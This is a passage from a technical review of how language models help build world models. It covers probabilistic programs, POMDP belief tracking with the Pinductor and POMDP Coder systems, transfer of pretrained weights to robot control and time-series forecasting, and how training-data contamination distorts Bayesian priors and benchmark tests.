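To test whether people reason in a similar way, Wong and colleagues compared the programs' answers with human judgements. Participants read the results of several matches in tug-of-war, canoe racing or biathlon. They judged how strong particular athletes were, how much effort they had made or how well they had shot, and who would win a new match. They gave five answers to each question to show how uncertain they were. In the first experiment, 78 people read a full explanation of what decides a match. In the second, 80 people saw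 only the names of the main factors. In the third, 20 people also read a comment that another participant had made up, for example that one athlete had a stomach virus.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote the programs. In all three experiments, the programs' answers generally agreed with people's average judgements roughly as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. When the same language model answered the questions directly, or after reasoning in text, its answers were usually further from people's. The difference was largest in the third experiment, which introduced unexpected new facts. There was little difference for biathlon, a sport the participants said they didn't know well.

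The language model alone tended to give too much weight to surprising results. In one canoeing story, an athlete usually beat a rival but lost to her once. People still thought the rival was weak, but the language model rated her as particularly strong and predicted that her team would win next time. A probabilistic program can account for the one loss because it includes the possibility that the better athlete may not have tried in that race.

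The athletes were invented and had no true strengths to check against, so agreement with people doesn't show that the programs were right. The human answers were also noisy, and the third experiment used only nine stories. Wong and colleagues did not test newer reasoning models, which they expect to do better at answering directly and at writing programs.

Llama was better at suggesting relevant variables than at building the concepts needed to connect them. It could recombine ideas from the example programs in its prompt, but it rarely invented new ones. For example, it could not properly represent an injury that affects only later matches until the researchers supplied functions for "before" and "after".

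### Keeping track of a hidden state

These programs answer questions about a finished series of events. A robot has to act, look at the result and act again, and for this researchers use a POMDP. It consists of sets of possible states s, actions a and observations o, together with:

- a transition model T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- an observation model O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o after arriving in s′
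- a reward function R(s, a, s′)
- an initial-state distribution, which gives the probability of starting in each state
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The robot can't look up the state, so it keeps a belief state b(s), which is a probability for every state it might be in. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

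The sum carries the old belief forward through the action. Multiplying by O then favours the states that would explain the observation.

In an invented example, a robot is in a corridor with three squares and a red door beside square 3. It is equally likely to be on square 1 or square 2. It drives forward, but its wheels slip 20% of the time, leaving it in place. Its camera then reports a red door, which happens 90% of the time on square 3 and 10% of the time elsewhere.

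| Square | Belief before | After the move | Probability of the report | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 12% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 86% |

A table like this becomes too large for a building with thousands of possible states. A particle filter replaces it with a list of guesses, called particles, each a complete possible state. In the corridor, ten particles could start with five on square 1 and five on square 2. The filter runs the transition program on every particle, which might leave one on square 1, five on square 2 and four on square 3. It then weights each particle by the probability of the camera's report given that particle's state, and draws ten new particles in proportion to the weights. About nine of them will be on square 3.

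### Testing a program without seeing the state

The belief update needs a transition model and an observation model, and a language model can draft both as code. Checking the draft is harder when the states are hidden, because the record contains only actions, observations and rewards.

A wrong prediction doesn't by itself show which function in the draft to repair. Suppose the draft predicts that the robot will see the red door, but the camera shows a bare wall. The transition rule could be wrong because it ignores slipping wheels, or the observation rule could be wrong because the door isn't visible from that square. It could also be that both rules are right and the robot started further back than the draft assumed.

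*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents POMDP Coder, which avoids the problem by giving the system the true states once an episode is over. The agent still acts without seeing the full state. The language model writes the four parts of the world model in separate calls, and the system can compare a draft's predictions with the states that occurred. This is easy in a simulator, which stores every state. A robot in a crowded building never gets such a record, and neither does a card player whose opponent doesn't show their hand.

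One variant of Lehrach and colleagues' system for two-player games does not need access to the hidden states, but it assumes deterministic rules and requires a hidden history that reproduces every observation exactly.

### How Pinductor learns from observations alone

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* introduces a system called Pinductor, short for "POMDP-inductor", which never sees the hidden states and doesn't require exact matches. It adapts the loop of drafting, testing and revising:

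1. The prompt contains a description of the task, a code template and a few recorded attempts. For the main tasks, the researchers collected ten attempts by hand and included failures as well as successes.
2. The language model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, drafts four functions in one reply. They cover the initial state, the transitions, the observations and the rewards.
3. A particle filter with ten particles runs the draft through each recorded attempt, using the recorded actions.
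4. The system scores the draft by how closely its particles predict the recorded observations.
5. The language model receives the code, the score and the worst failures, and writes up to five revised versions. After several rounds, the system picks one of the best-scoring drafts.
6. A planner uses the chosen program to act. After each episode, the system adds the new record to the data and revises the program again.

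The template defines a state as a grid, a position, a direction and a carried object, but it doesn't give their values during the recorded attempts. It also names the actions and the types of object, such as "key" and "lava". For the grid worlds, the prompt printed in the paper also includes a finished function that computes the agent's view from the full grid, so the language model has little left to do for the observation model.

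The scoring in step 4 has to tolerate near misses. A drafted observation function usually predicts one exact view. If the system demanded a perfect match, a single wrong cell could eliminate every particle, and a nearly correct draft would score no better than a useless one. Pinductor therefore gives partial credit. In the grid worlds, the agent sees a patch of three by three cells and occupies one of them itself. If a share r of the other eight cells matches the record, the distance between the two views is −log r³, apart from a tiny constant. The particle's weight is then

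exp(−distance / 0.2) = r¹⁵

A particle with all eight cells right has a weight of 1. One wrong cell reduces the weight to 0.13, and two wrong cells reduce it to 0.013. A wrong direction or a wrong carried object multiplies the weight by a further 0.007.

The score for one step is the weighted average of the logarithms of these weights, with each particle counted in proportion to its weight. Suppose there are two particles, one that matches perfectly and one with a wrong cell. The logarithms of their weights are 0 and −2.0, and their shares of the total weight are 88% and 12%, so the step scores −0.24. The system adds up the step scores in each recorded attempt and averages the totals over the attempts.

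The researchers point out that this score isn't the probability of the data under the draft. Choosing a program by this score differs from choosing one by Bayes' rule. If one particle in ten matches perfectly and the other nine are far off, the step scores almost 0, because the nine have almost no weight. A full calculation would count them too and give log 0.1, or −2.3. The score therefore does little to penalise a draft that spreads its guesses widely. There is also no explicit prior over programs, so the language model's knowledge affects the result only through the drafts it proposes.

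To help with the missing states, the system also runs the transition functions of all the drafts so far on the same particles and looks for situations where their predictions differ. Its measure of disagreement is 0 when all the drafts agree, 0.5 when four drafts split two against two, and 1 when each draft predicts something different. The next prompt lists the situations with the most disagreement, which shows the language model where the rules are still uncertain.

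### What the loop achieved

The researchers tested Pinductor on five tasks from Minigrid, the grid worlds that WorldCoder also learned, but the agent could see only a small patch in front of it. It had to cross an empty room, find a goal in a random corner, pass through a gap in a wall of lava, unlock a door, or find a goal somewhere in four connected rooms. In a sixth task, Block, a gripper had to stack six blocks in order while seeing only the column below it. The last task was MineSweeper on boards of three sizes.

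The table gives the share of episodes won, with 30 test episodes per task for Pinductor and POMDP Coder. "Single draft" means the language model wrote one program and the planner used it without revision. DreamerV3 trains a neural world model without a language model, and here it starts from the same recorded attempts. "Correct model" is a handwritten model of the true rules, run with Pinductor's filter and planner.

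| Task | Single draft | Pinductor | POMDP Coder | DreamerV3 | Correct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 30% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Corners | 14% | 83% | 80% | 97% | 93% |
| Lava | 8% | 83% | 90% | 39% | 90% |
| Unlock | 11% | 53% | 70% | 87% | 100% |
| Four Rooms | 5% | 80% | 60% | 91% | 80% |
| Block | 49% | 60% | 100% | 75% | 97% |
| MineSweeper, small board | 14% | 67% | 67% | 20% | 60% |

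Pinductor did about as well as POMDP Coder on most tasks without seeing any states. With so few episodes, the differences on the grid worlds could be due to chance, but the difference on Block is too large to be chance.

Pinductor also played only three episodes of its own, against 1,000 for DreamerV3. The claim that it is up to 330 times more sample-efficient comes from this ratio. If we count the ten recorded attempts that both methods started with, the ratio on the grid worlds is 1,010 to 13, or about 78. DreamerV3 still won more often on Corners, Unlock, Four Rooms and Block. A version of PPO with a memory, trained for 1,000 episodes without the recorded attempts, never won more often than Pinductor. Neither DreamerV3 nor PPO received a description of the task, so the comparison measures the combined value of the description and the language model.

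The language model did much worse when it chose the actions itself from what the agent had seen. It won 10% of episodes on Lava and Four Rooms and none on Unlock. On Block it won 50%, not far behind Pinductor, and on the small MineSweeper board it won as often as Pinductor.

Pinductor was inexpensive to run. An average run on the grid worlds cost 22 cents and took 14 calls to the language model and about 40 minutes. The choice of language model mattered more than the cost. With Qwen3 14B, a much smaller model, Pinductor won 10% of episodes on Lava and none on Unlock. With Claude Opus 4.7, it won 87% and 50%, almost the same as with Qwen 3.6 Plus. The researchers interpret this to mean that once a language model can write a usable program for these tasks, a stronger one adds little.

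The researchers compared the single drafts with the true rules in every possible situation and found that 40 of 49 drafts for Four Rooms had exactly the right transition, observation and reward functions. These drafts still won only about one episode in twenty, so the gap between a single draft and the full loop is weaker evidence than it seems that most of the improvement came from the data. The researchers attribute the losses to belief tracking and planning, but the handwritten model won 80% of episodes with the same filter and planner.

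The more likely cause is the fourth function, the initial state, which the audit left out. It determines where the particles start, and if none of them starts in the right position, the filter has trouble finding it later. The same pattern appears in the empty room, where 43 of 50 drafts had the other three functions exactly right but only 30% of episodes ended in a win. If this explanation is correct, the language model got the rules of these well-known games right on the first attempt, and the loop mainly corrected assumptions about where things were. But on Lava and Unlock, only about one draft in ten had the rules exactly right, so the loop had more to correct.

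### Where it failed

In Block, one wrong rule can do a lot of damage. The researchers checked every program that Pinductor used against the true rules in all 423,360 combinations of state and action. The program was exactly right in 63% of the test episodes, and Pinductor solved 95% of those. It solved none of the other 37%.

All the wrong programs had the same error. When the gripper tries to move past the end of the row, it should stay where it is, but in these programs it reappeared at the other end. The recorded attempts came from a perfect player who never bumped into the edge in 780 steps, so both rules fitted the data equally well. The wrong rule also made moving past the edge look like a shortcut, so the planner tried it repeatedly. Playing more episodes didn't reliably help. Two of the ten runs began with the wrong rule and kept it. Three others began with a correct program and switched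 to the wrong rule during revision, and only one of them switched back.

A wrong rule can also do little harm. On Lava, half of the runs ended with a program that treated lava as a wall, although in the real game the agent can step into lava, which ends the episode. These runs had an average reward of 0.46, compared with 0.51 for the runs with a correct program. The error hardly affects what the agent does because the planner avoids lava under either rule.

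An explicit model has little value if the agent can't compute with it fast enough. On the larger MineSweeper boards, Pinductor won no episodes. Even with the correct model, the agent won only 3% on the medium board and none on the large one, so the program wasn't the main problem. A win takes 30 safe clicks in a row on the medium board and 54 on the large one. The filter had only 80 particles to represent about 1.9 million possible layouts on the medium board and about 150 billion on the large one. The language model choosing its own clicks from the same limited view won 13% on the medium board.

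In preliminary tests on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, both Pinductor and POMDP Coder did poorly. Some drafts contained sensible equations of motion, so the researchers suspect that the difficulty was in finding the right numbers to put in them. Revising code is a clumsy way to fit numbers, and standard statistical methods might work better.

The tests also contain less randomness than one might expect for a method built on probabilities. In versions of the grid worlds where the starting positions and layout varied more between episodes, Pinductor's results fell but stayed close to POMDP Coder's. Because this variation didn't make the outcomes of actions uncertain, these tests provide little evidence about randomness like that of the slipping wheels in the corridor.

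The language model was itself a source of randomness. When the researchers sent the same Block request 50 times with the same random seed, 18 replies (36%) contained an exactly correct program. The first three replies each contained a different program. An audit elsewhere in the paper found 44 exact programs among 50 single drafts for the same task, and the researchers don't explain the difference. Single drafts won 49% of episodes, which fits the lower figure better, although mistakes in the initial-state function could reconcile the higher figure with that win rate. Either way, a builder who makes only one request may get a bad program by chance.

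### Which information the language model needed

Pinductor's prompt combines a description, meaningful names, a code template and recorded attempts. In separate tests, the researchers removed the description, replaced the names and stripped the comments from the template.

Removing the description hurt performance on all four of the harder grid worlds. The table shows average rewards, which are lower than win rates because a slow win earns less. The last column gives results for a simple method that counts how often each outcome occurred in 1,000 recorded attempts, with the true states visible.

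| Task | Pinductor, full description | Pinductor, no description | Counting, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Unlock | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Four Rooms | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Lava | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Without a description, Pinductor still did about as well on average as the counting method with a hundred times as many recorded attempts. These results come from only nine episodes per task, so small differences mean little, but the loss on Lava is clear. The full description of that task mentions that the lava fills one column except for a single gap, and that the column and the gap move between episodes. An agent that sees nine cells at a time would need many attempts to learn this.

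On Block, the researchers changed the prompt for single drafts and counted how many had exactly correct rules:

| Change to the prompt | Drafts | Exactly correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 36% |
| Generic class names | 20 | 55% |
| No comments in the template | 10 | 0% |
| Neutral sentence instead of the description | 10 | 10% |

Giving generic names to the classes, which are the named data types in the template, had no detectable effect. The samples are small enough for chance to explain the apparent improvement to 55%. The drafts written without the comments scored 0% because their reward functions returned results in the wrong form, but 70% of them still had exactly the right transitions. Replacing the description did the most harm, since only 30% of the resulting programs ran.

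Names mattered more when they referred to things in the world. When the researchers replaced the names of environments and objects in the grid worlds with less informative labels, Pinductor did worse across the tasks. POMDP Coder's performance fell less and sometimes improved. It could still learn what an object does from the recorded states, whatever the object was called.

In a further test, a language model received only actions and observations, without names. It could recover the structure of seven environments, including how things moved and changed, but not always what the task was. On Block, it worked out that there were stacks, a gripper and only one visible column. On Unlock, it usually identified the key, the door and the action that opens the door. It could not identify lava as dangerous, because the test left out rewards and didn't show when an episode ended. It didn't recognise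 MineSweeper at all, and one of its guesses was a card-matching game.

A language model may still use prior knowledge of the benchmark after the names are replaced. In the test with uninformative labels, MiniGrid's name still appeared in the output of 48 of Pinductor's 50 runs. The new labels had therefore failed to disguise a public benchmark from 2018, though this doesn't prove that the language model relied on remembered code. Block is a better check on memory because the researchers wrote their own version of it. Eight of the ten Block runs still had the correct rule for the edge of the row before they played any test episodes. The data contained no evidence for that rule and the description didn't mention it, so it probably came from the language model's general prior that things stop at an edge.

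## Do the language model's weights help as initial parameters?

The methods so far use the language model's output, whether a number, an arrow or a program. A builder can instead copy the model's weights into a new network and train that network on data from the domain. To test whether the copied weights help, researchers also train the same network from random weights (random initialisation) and compare the results. Most of these experiments use data other than text, such as the movements of a simulated robot or a series of past measurements.

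A builder could use one of the resulting networks as a component of a structured model, for instance to predict the next lift journey from earlier ones, but none of the networks is itself a structured model.

### Fitting a text network to other data

Most language models are transformers, which have three main parts. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers, called blocks, then combines information from different positions in the sequence and transforms the vector at each position. Finally, an output layer turns the resulting vectors into probabilities for the next token. The blocks receive only vectors, so they can process anything converted into vectors of the right length. People building world models usually keep the blocks and adapt the embedding table and output layer.

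One method is to treat ranges of numbers as words. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, used it to turn Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, into a time-series forecaster. They rescaled each series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, divided the range from −5 to 5 into 1,024 equal bins, and assigned the bins to the first 1,024 places in the embedding table. Suppose the robot's recent lift journeys average 2 minutes, with a standard deviation of 0.5 minutes. A journey of 2.6 minutes is 1.2 standard deviations above average, which puts it in the 635th bin. Until training changes it, that bin's vector is the one the language model used for an unrelated fragment of text.

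The other common method adds a new layer that converts measurements directly into vectors. *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Reid, Yamada and Gu, 2022) did this for simulated robots. One new layer multiplied the robot's state by a matrix to produce a vector of the right length, and another turned the network's output into an action.

The builder also has to decide which weights to train. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. Freezing the blocks leaves the copied weights as they are and trains only the two ends. A compromise, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps each copied weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a small correction:

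W = W₀ + BA

Training changes only B and A, which are long, thin matrices. In the small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, W₀ might have 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they together contain 24,576 weights, about 4% as many as W₀.

### Facts or a good starting point?

Copied weights could help for two different reasons. They might contain facts about the world, such as that lifts are slower at lunchtime. Or they might contain general methods for processing sequences, such as looking back for a repeated pattern, that help the new model train quickly. Facts about lifts would be useful for modelling an office building, but the general methods could help just as much in a domain that no text describes.

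Experiments with numerical data help distinguish these explanations. The forecaster in the lift example receives the 635th bin, without the word "lift" or "lunchtime". Even if the weights contain the fact about lunchtime, the network can't connect it to these numbers from the input. A gain on such data is therefore evidence for general habits or a good starting point.

### From Wikipedia to simulated robots

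Reid and colleagues worked on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act only from recorded attempts. They used the Decision Transformer, a network that reads each attempt as a sequence of future rewards, states and actions, and learns to predict the next action. It can be used to test whether starting from a language model's weights helps, although it isn't a world model because it doesn't predict how the world will change.

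A network that started from GPT-2's weights averaged 80.1 on nine datasets of simulated robots, where 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. The published scores for the Decision Transformer, which was trained from random weights, averaged 74.7. Reid and colleagues also spent six hours training their own language model on Wikipedia, with three layers and as many parameters as the Decision Transformer. A network that started from that model's weights averaged 78.3. A model that small can't contain many facts, so this result is evidence for the second explanation.

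The larger benefit was speed. The tiny model came close to its best score in 36 to 48 minutes, while the Decision Transformer took around three hours. However, the Decision Transformer ran on its original code, so some of the difference may come from the software.

*On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (Takagi, 2022) repeated three of these tests with a stricter control, GPT-2's architecture with random weights. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison with a system called LaMo. Takagi fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights, while Shi, Liu and colleagues froze its blocks and trained LoRA corrections. The LaMo scores here are averages over four dataset sizes.

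| Simulated robot | Takagi, GPT-2 weights | Takagi, random weights | LaMo, GPT-2 weights | LaMo, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79.5 | 67.7 | 64.2 | 52.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 48.4 | 48.6 | 41.1 | 41.0 |
| Walker2d | 71.2 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 68.0 |

Hopper, a one-legged robot, accounted for nearly all of the gain in Takagi's tests and about three quarters of the gain in LaMo's. An average over several tasks can therefore make the benefit look general when most of it comes from one task.

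Takagi also looked for the source of the gain. GPT-2's weights changed little during training. When the network was given only the current moment, it still scored 83.7 on Hopper, while the randomly initialized version scored about zero. Putting a single pretrained block into an otherwise random network sped up learning on Hopper for 11 of the 12 blocks. Takagi suggests that the pretrained blocks contain a useful way of handling context. But a network restricted to the current moment has almost no context to handle, so a better starting point for training explains that result at least as well. The analysis used only one random seed, so the results might differ with another.

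Reid and colleagues found that weights from a network trained on images instead reduced the average score to 3.7, and they took this as a sign that text and recorded attempts have a similar sequential structure. Takagi found that a few parameters produced very large gradients during training (the gradient is the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error). The training procedure caps the total size, so these parameters left little room for the others to change, which may explain part of the failure. When Shi and colleagues used weights from an image model in LaMo and tested them on Atari games, the average score was 114, close to the Decision Transformer's 118. GPT-2's weights scored 166, so text still had an advantage, but starting from images didn't always lower the score by much.

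### How much comes from pretraining?

LaMo is much larger than the Decision Transformer, converts the robot's measurements with small neural networks instead of single layers, and continues to be trained to predict Wikipedia text while it learns to control the robot. To separate the effect of the language model's weights from these differences, Shi and colleagues tested LaMo with random weights in the frozen blocks, keeping everything else the same.

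| Tasks | LaMo with GPT-2's weights | LaMo with random weights | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only for success (9 tests) | 36.7 | 31.6 | 23.3 |
| Rewards at every step (12 tests) | 58.8 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

LaMo kept about two thirds of its advantage over the Decision Transformer without any pretrained weights. Frozen random blocks can be useful because they combine the inputs in many arbitrary ways, and the trained parts learn to pick out the helpful combinations. Comparing LaMo only with the Decision Transformer would have made it look as if the pretrained weights added 13 to 15 points, when they added about 5.

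Shi and colleagues also tested whether the text itself mattered. They trained one network with GPT-2's architecture on Wikipedia articles and another on the same articles with the words shuffled. Both then did about as well as the Decision Transformer, but worse than GPT-2's original weights on some tasks. This gap is weak evidence that sentence structure matters, because GPT-2 had also trained on far more text. They found no substantial improvement with LLaMA, a larger and more capable language model. If factual knowledge were responsible for the gains, one would expect LLaMA to help more.

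### Two time-series studies that disagree

A faster start is useful, but two studies disagree on whether the copied weights still matter after long training. In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) found a lasting advantage in time-series forecasting, whereas Roger and colleagues found that the advantage disappeared. Three researchers worked on both studies.

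| | Riachi and colleagues | Roger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | T5, in sizes from 60 to 770 million parameters | Qwen3-0.6B |
| Architecture | Reads the whole input with an encoder, then predicts with a decoder | Decoder only |
| Training data | LOTSA collection | GiftEval collection |
| Conversion of numbers | Bins and two other methods | Bins |
| Random seeds | 3 | 1 |
| Final result | Random weights level off at a higher error | Similar error by training step 4,096 |

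Riachi and colleagues measure the benefit as the amount of data saved:

data saved = (data needed from random weights) − (data needed from pretrained weights)

The data saved by pretraining is the amount a network needs to reach a given error from random weights, minus the amount it needs from pretrained ones. If those amounts are 12 million and 2 million values, the saving is 10 million. If the network with random weights levels off before it reaches that error, no amount of data is enough, so the saving is infinite. Riachi and colleagues found that at all three model sizes, the networks with random weights stopped improving, while the pretrained ones were still improving when training ended.

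In the other study, Roger and colleagues measured forecasting error with a score that covers the whole predicted distribution (lower is better). After 128 training steps, full fine-tuning gave an error of 49.5 from pretrained weights and 151.8 from random ones on one-step forecasts. With LoRA, the errors were 20.1 and 154.5. On 64-step forecasts, two of the four training methods showed almost no benefit from pretraining at this stage. The appendix reports that both starting points led to similar error by training step 4,096 with every training method. One method kept the blocks frozen, so frozen random blocks eventually did about as well as frozen pretrained ones. The main text, however, describes the pretrained networks as reaching lower error.

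The training settings could explain part of the disagreement. In Riachi and colleagues' study, larger networks did better than smaller ones when training started from pretrained weights, but worse when it started from random weights. A larger network should be able to represent anything a smaller one can, which suggests that the training procedure was poorly suited to the larger networks with random weights. The researchers tested many settings on the medium-sized network, and pretrained weights did better with most of them. But the highest learning rate they tried was 0.001, while Roger and colleagues went up to 0.003. The learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights, and random weights may need larger steps.

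The type of network could also matter, since neither study tested the other's. But it can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier project called Chronos also trained T5 on binned time series and, according to Riachi and colleagues, found only limited gains from pretrained weights.

The two studies may differ less than their conclusions suggest. Roger and colleagues evaluated their networks on 1,000 series with one random seed, which could make a small remaining gap hard to see. Riachi and colleagues averaged over three seeds but stopped before the pretrained networks had converged, so the final size of the gap is unknown. A direct test would train both networks on the same data, with the settings tuned separately for each starting point.

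The studies do agree that pretrained weights usually save training time. In Roger and colleagues' main comparison, full fine-tuning took 6.8 times as many steps to reach the same error from random weights as from pretrained ones. One exception is Flan-T5, a version of T5 with extra training to follow instructions. Riachi and colleagues found that its weights did worse than random weights for the first 6 million values and never caught up with plain T5's, even though Flan-T5 is better at language tasks. A model without instruction training may therefore be a better source of initial weights.

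### Why pretrained weights might train faster

Roger and colleagues' explanation is based on gradients. Each time series in the training data produces its own gradient. If one gradient would increase a weight and another would decrease it, the changes cancel and the network learns little. The researchers measured how well the gradients from 32 series aligned. With pretrained weights, the gradients were aligned from the first step, but with random weights they were barely aligned until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, when the error also began to fall.

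By contrast, Takagi found that on the robot data, gradients from different examples conflicted more when the model started from GPT-2's weights than from random ones. The two studies used different tasks and different measures. Takagi measured the worst conflict between any two examples, while Roger and colleagues measured the average agreement. But GPT-2's weights still helped on Hopper, so agreement between gradients can't fully explain the benefit.

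Roger and colleagues also argue that a language model already contains patterns that resemble real time series. They ran 1,920 Wikipedia passages through the pretrained network and used a linear layer to turn the vector at each token into a number, so that each passage became a curve. They trained the layer to make each curve resemble a real series. The curves' closest matches included 686 different series, compared with 54 when the network had random weights and 4 when it had pretrained weights but received random tokens.

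The resemblance was moderate. On new passages, the average squared difference between a curve and its closest match was 0.72. For two curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this difference equals 2 × (1 − correlation), so the correlation was about 0.64, even though the researchers had picked the best match from 10,000 series. The experiment shows that text produces varied, structured activity in the network, but not that this activity is why training goes faster.

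Full fine-tuning can also destroy what the model learned from text. After Roger and colleagues trained the network on time series, it became much worse at predicting text. LaMo preserved this ability by continuing to train on Wikipedia. The extra training also improved control in a simulated kitchen, where the network otherwise overfitted the recorded attempts, but made little difference to control elsewhere.

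### When the data are in words

The facts a language model has learned are more likely to help when the environment's states are described in text. The network can then keep its original embedding table and output layer, so a word like "kitchen" keeps its usual associations. Li and colleagues trained two small language models this way on ALFWorld, the simulated household, and they predicted the next state much more accurately than a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5.

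That comparison shows the value of training on the domain but gives little evidence about the value of the initial weights. A network that started with random weights would have to learn both English and the household's rules from the same episodes, so it would probably need more of them. If it did worse, the cause could be its poor English rather than a lack of facts about kitchens. Replacing the names of objects with invented words throughout the data could help separate these causes, because the pretrained network would keep its grammar but lose most of what it could infer from the names.

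*DecisionLLM* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a written description of the task, together with the recorded states, actions and rewards as vectors from a separate encoder. Training starts from the weights of instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and changes all of them. In a maze where the agent has to guide a ball to a target, the system scored 131 with a model of 0.5 billion parameters and 145 with one of 1.5 billion. The Decision Transformer scored 64, and an extended version of it scored 110. When the language model received the numbers as ordinary text, it scored −8, slightly worse than random actions. Lv and colleagues attribute this to language models processing numbers such as "3.0" and "15.0" as just different tokens.

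This is good evidence for converting numbers into vectors instead of writing them out. It doesn't show how much the pretrained weights contributed, because the system also differs from the Decision Transformer in size and in having a task description. Lv and colleagues also report the best score from repeated evaluations during training, which tends to overstate performance in normal use.

### Using copied weights in a structured model

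In the world model for the robot in the office building, a network with copied weights could predict lift journeys. The builder can give the network's inputs and output clear meanings, such as the times of previous journeys and the time of the next one. The rest of the model can then remain a graph or a program that people can edit. They can test or replace the network, but they can't correct individual rules inside it.

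The lack of data is a more serious obstacle. After 128 training steps and about 8.4 million values, Roger and colleagues' pretrained networks still had larger errors one step ahead than ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. A robot that recorded one lift journey every minute would need 16 years to collect that many values. The builder could first train the network on time series from elsewhere, but then much of its knowledge would come from those series rather than the language model. With only four journeys, a simple regression with an elicited prior is more sensible.

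Copied weights also lack something that a prior has, which is a stated strength. Suppose the language model's estimate of the lunchtime delay is 1.5 minutes and the robot's journeys average 3 minutes. In the simplest form of training, each step moves the estimate a fixed share η of the way towards the data, so after j steps

estimate = 3 + (1 − η)ʲ × (1.5 − 3)

With η = 0.1, the estimate is 2.11 minutes after 5 steps and 2.99 after 50, whether the robot has recorded 4 journeys or 400. Bayes' rule, with the earlier prior worth 16 journeys, gives 1.80 minutes after 4 journeys and 2.94 after 400. The starting value's influence thus depends on the length of training instead of the amount of evidence, which determines a prior's influence. In a large network, the starting point can matter even after long training, because many sets of weights fit the data equally well and the start affects which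 one training finds. A builder can check for this by training a second version of the component from random weights, with the same architecture and separately tuned settings, and comparing the two on journeys that neither has seen.

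## Does the transfer work in domains the language model has not met?

A fair test needs data that wasn't in the model's training data. This is hard to guarantee with a language model, because its training text may include the test data, the rules of the test game or a paper that gives the right answer. Researchers call this overlap contamination. A contaminated model can do well on a public benchmark by recalling its training text, but recall won't help a robot in an office building that nobody has written about.

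### Counting the same data twice

Contamination also distorts Bayesian estimates, because Bayes' rule assumes that the prior doesn't already contain the data. Suppose a language model has read a dataset D and summarises it accurately when someone asks for a prior. The answer is in effect a posterior, proportional to p(D | θ) p(θ). Updating it on D gives

p(D | θ) × p(D | θ) p(θ) = p(D | θ)² p(θ)

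so every observation counts twice.

Suppose 16 lift journeys took on average 3 minutes longer at lunchtime than usual, with the same noise as before, a standard deviation of 4 minutes. The standard deviation of the estimate is then 4/√16 = 1 minute. Now suppose the building's owner put the log of these journeys online, and a language model trained on it gives a prior with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Combining the two leaves the estimate at 3 minutes but reduces its standard deviation to 4/√32 = 0.71, as if there had been 32 journeys. The 95% interval shrinks from 1.96 minutes on either side to 1.39, and over many repetitions such intervals would contain the true value only about 83% of the time.

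Checking the estimate's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the estimate doesn't change. The Bayes factor, which Capstick and colleagues use to choose between priors, can even favour the contaminated prior, because it is higher for priors that predict the data better. In this example, it favours the memorised prior over a vague one (mean 0, standard deviation 10) by a factor of about 7, although the memorised prior contains only information already in the log.

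Text about other buildings doesn't cause this problem, and a prior should draw on it. The error arises only when the same observations inform both the prior and the update. That can happen even if the language model can't reproduce any row of the log, for instance if it has read a report that gives the averages. Correcting for the overlap afterwards requires knowing how much those observations contributed to the prior. The safest remedy is to update and test on data that is unpublished or was collected after the language model's training cutoff.

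### Telling recall from transfer

Testing on private data, such as AutoElicit's infection records, rules out recall of the test set, but the model's training data may still cover the subject. Language models are trained on plenty of text about urinary infections, so success on those records shows only that their general knowledge applies to new patients.

With a public table, a researcher can check for memorisation directly by showing the language model the column names and some rows and asking for the next row, or by hiding one value in each row and asking the model to fill it in. Suppose the lift log gives times to a tenth of a second, and the other columns leave about 100 equally plausible values for each time. A model that had never seen the log would get about one row in 100 exactly right, so a model that gets 20 out of 50 has almost certainly seen it. A low score is much weaker evidence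 that the data is new to the model, because the model may have read a summary, or may remember the rows but need a different prompt to produce them.

Evidence that a language model has already met a domain sometimes turns up by accident. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence). The older puzzles are grids of coloured cells, stored as numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. These matched the benchmark's colour code, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

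Gemini could have been contaminated without memorising the answers to the hidden puzzles. The foundation suspects a less direct form, in which a developer has a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. Such a model may never have seen a particular test puzzle, but it has had a lot of practice on puzzles of that type.

Renaming the variables removes the cues that trigger recall, but it also keeps the model from applying legitimate knowledge. When Zou and Liu hid the names of housing features, Claude Opus 4.7 fell back on an uninformative prior. It would have done so whether it had relied on remembered coefficients or on a general understanding of houses. Withholding information one piece at a time, as the Pinductor experiments did with descriptions and names, shows which pieces matter but not whether the model used them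 to recall or to reason.

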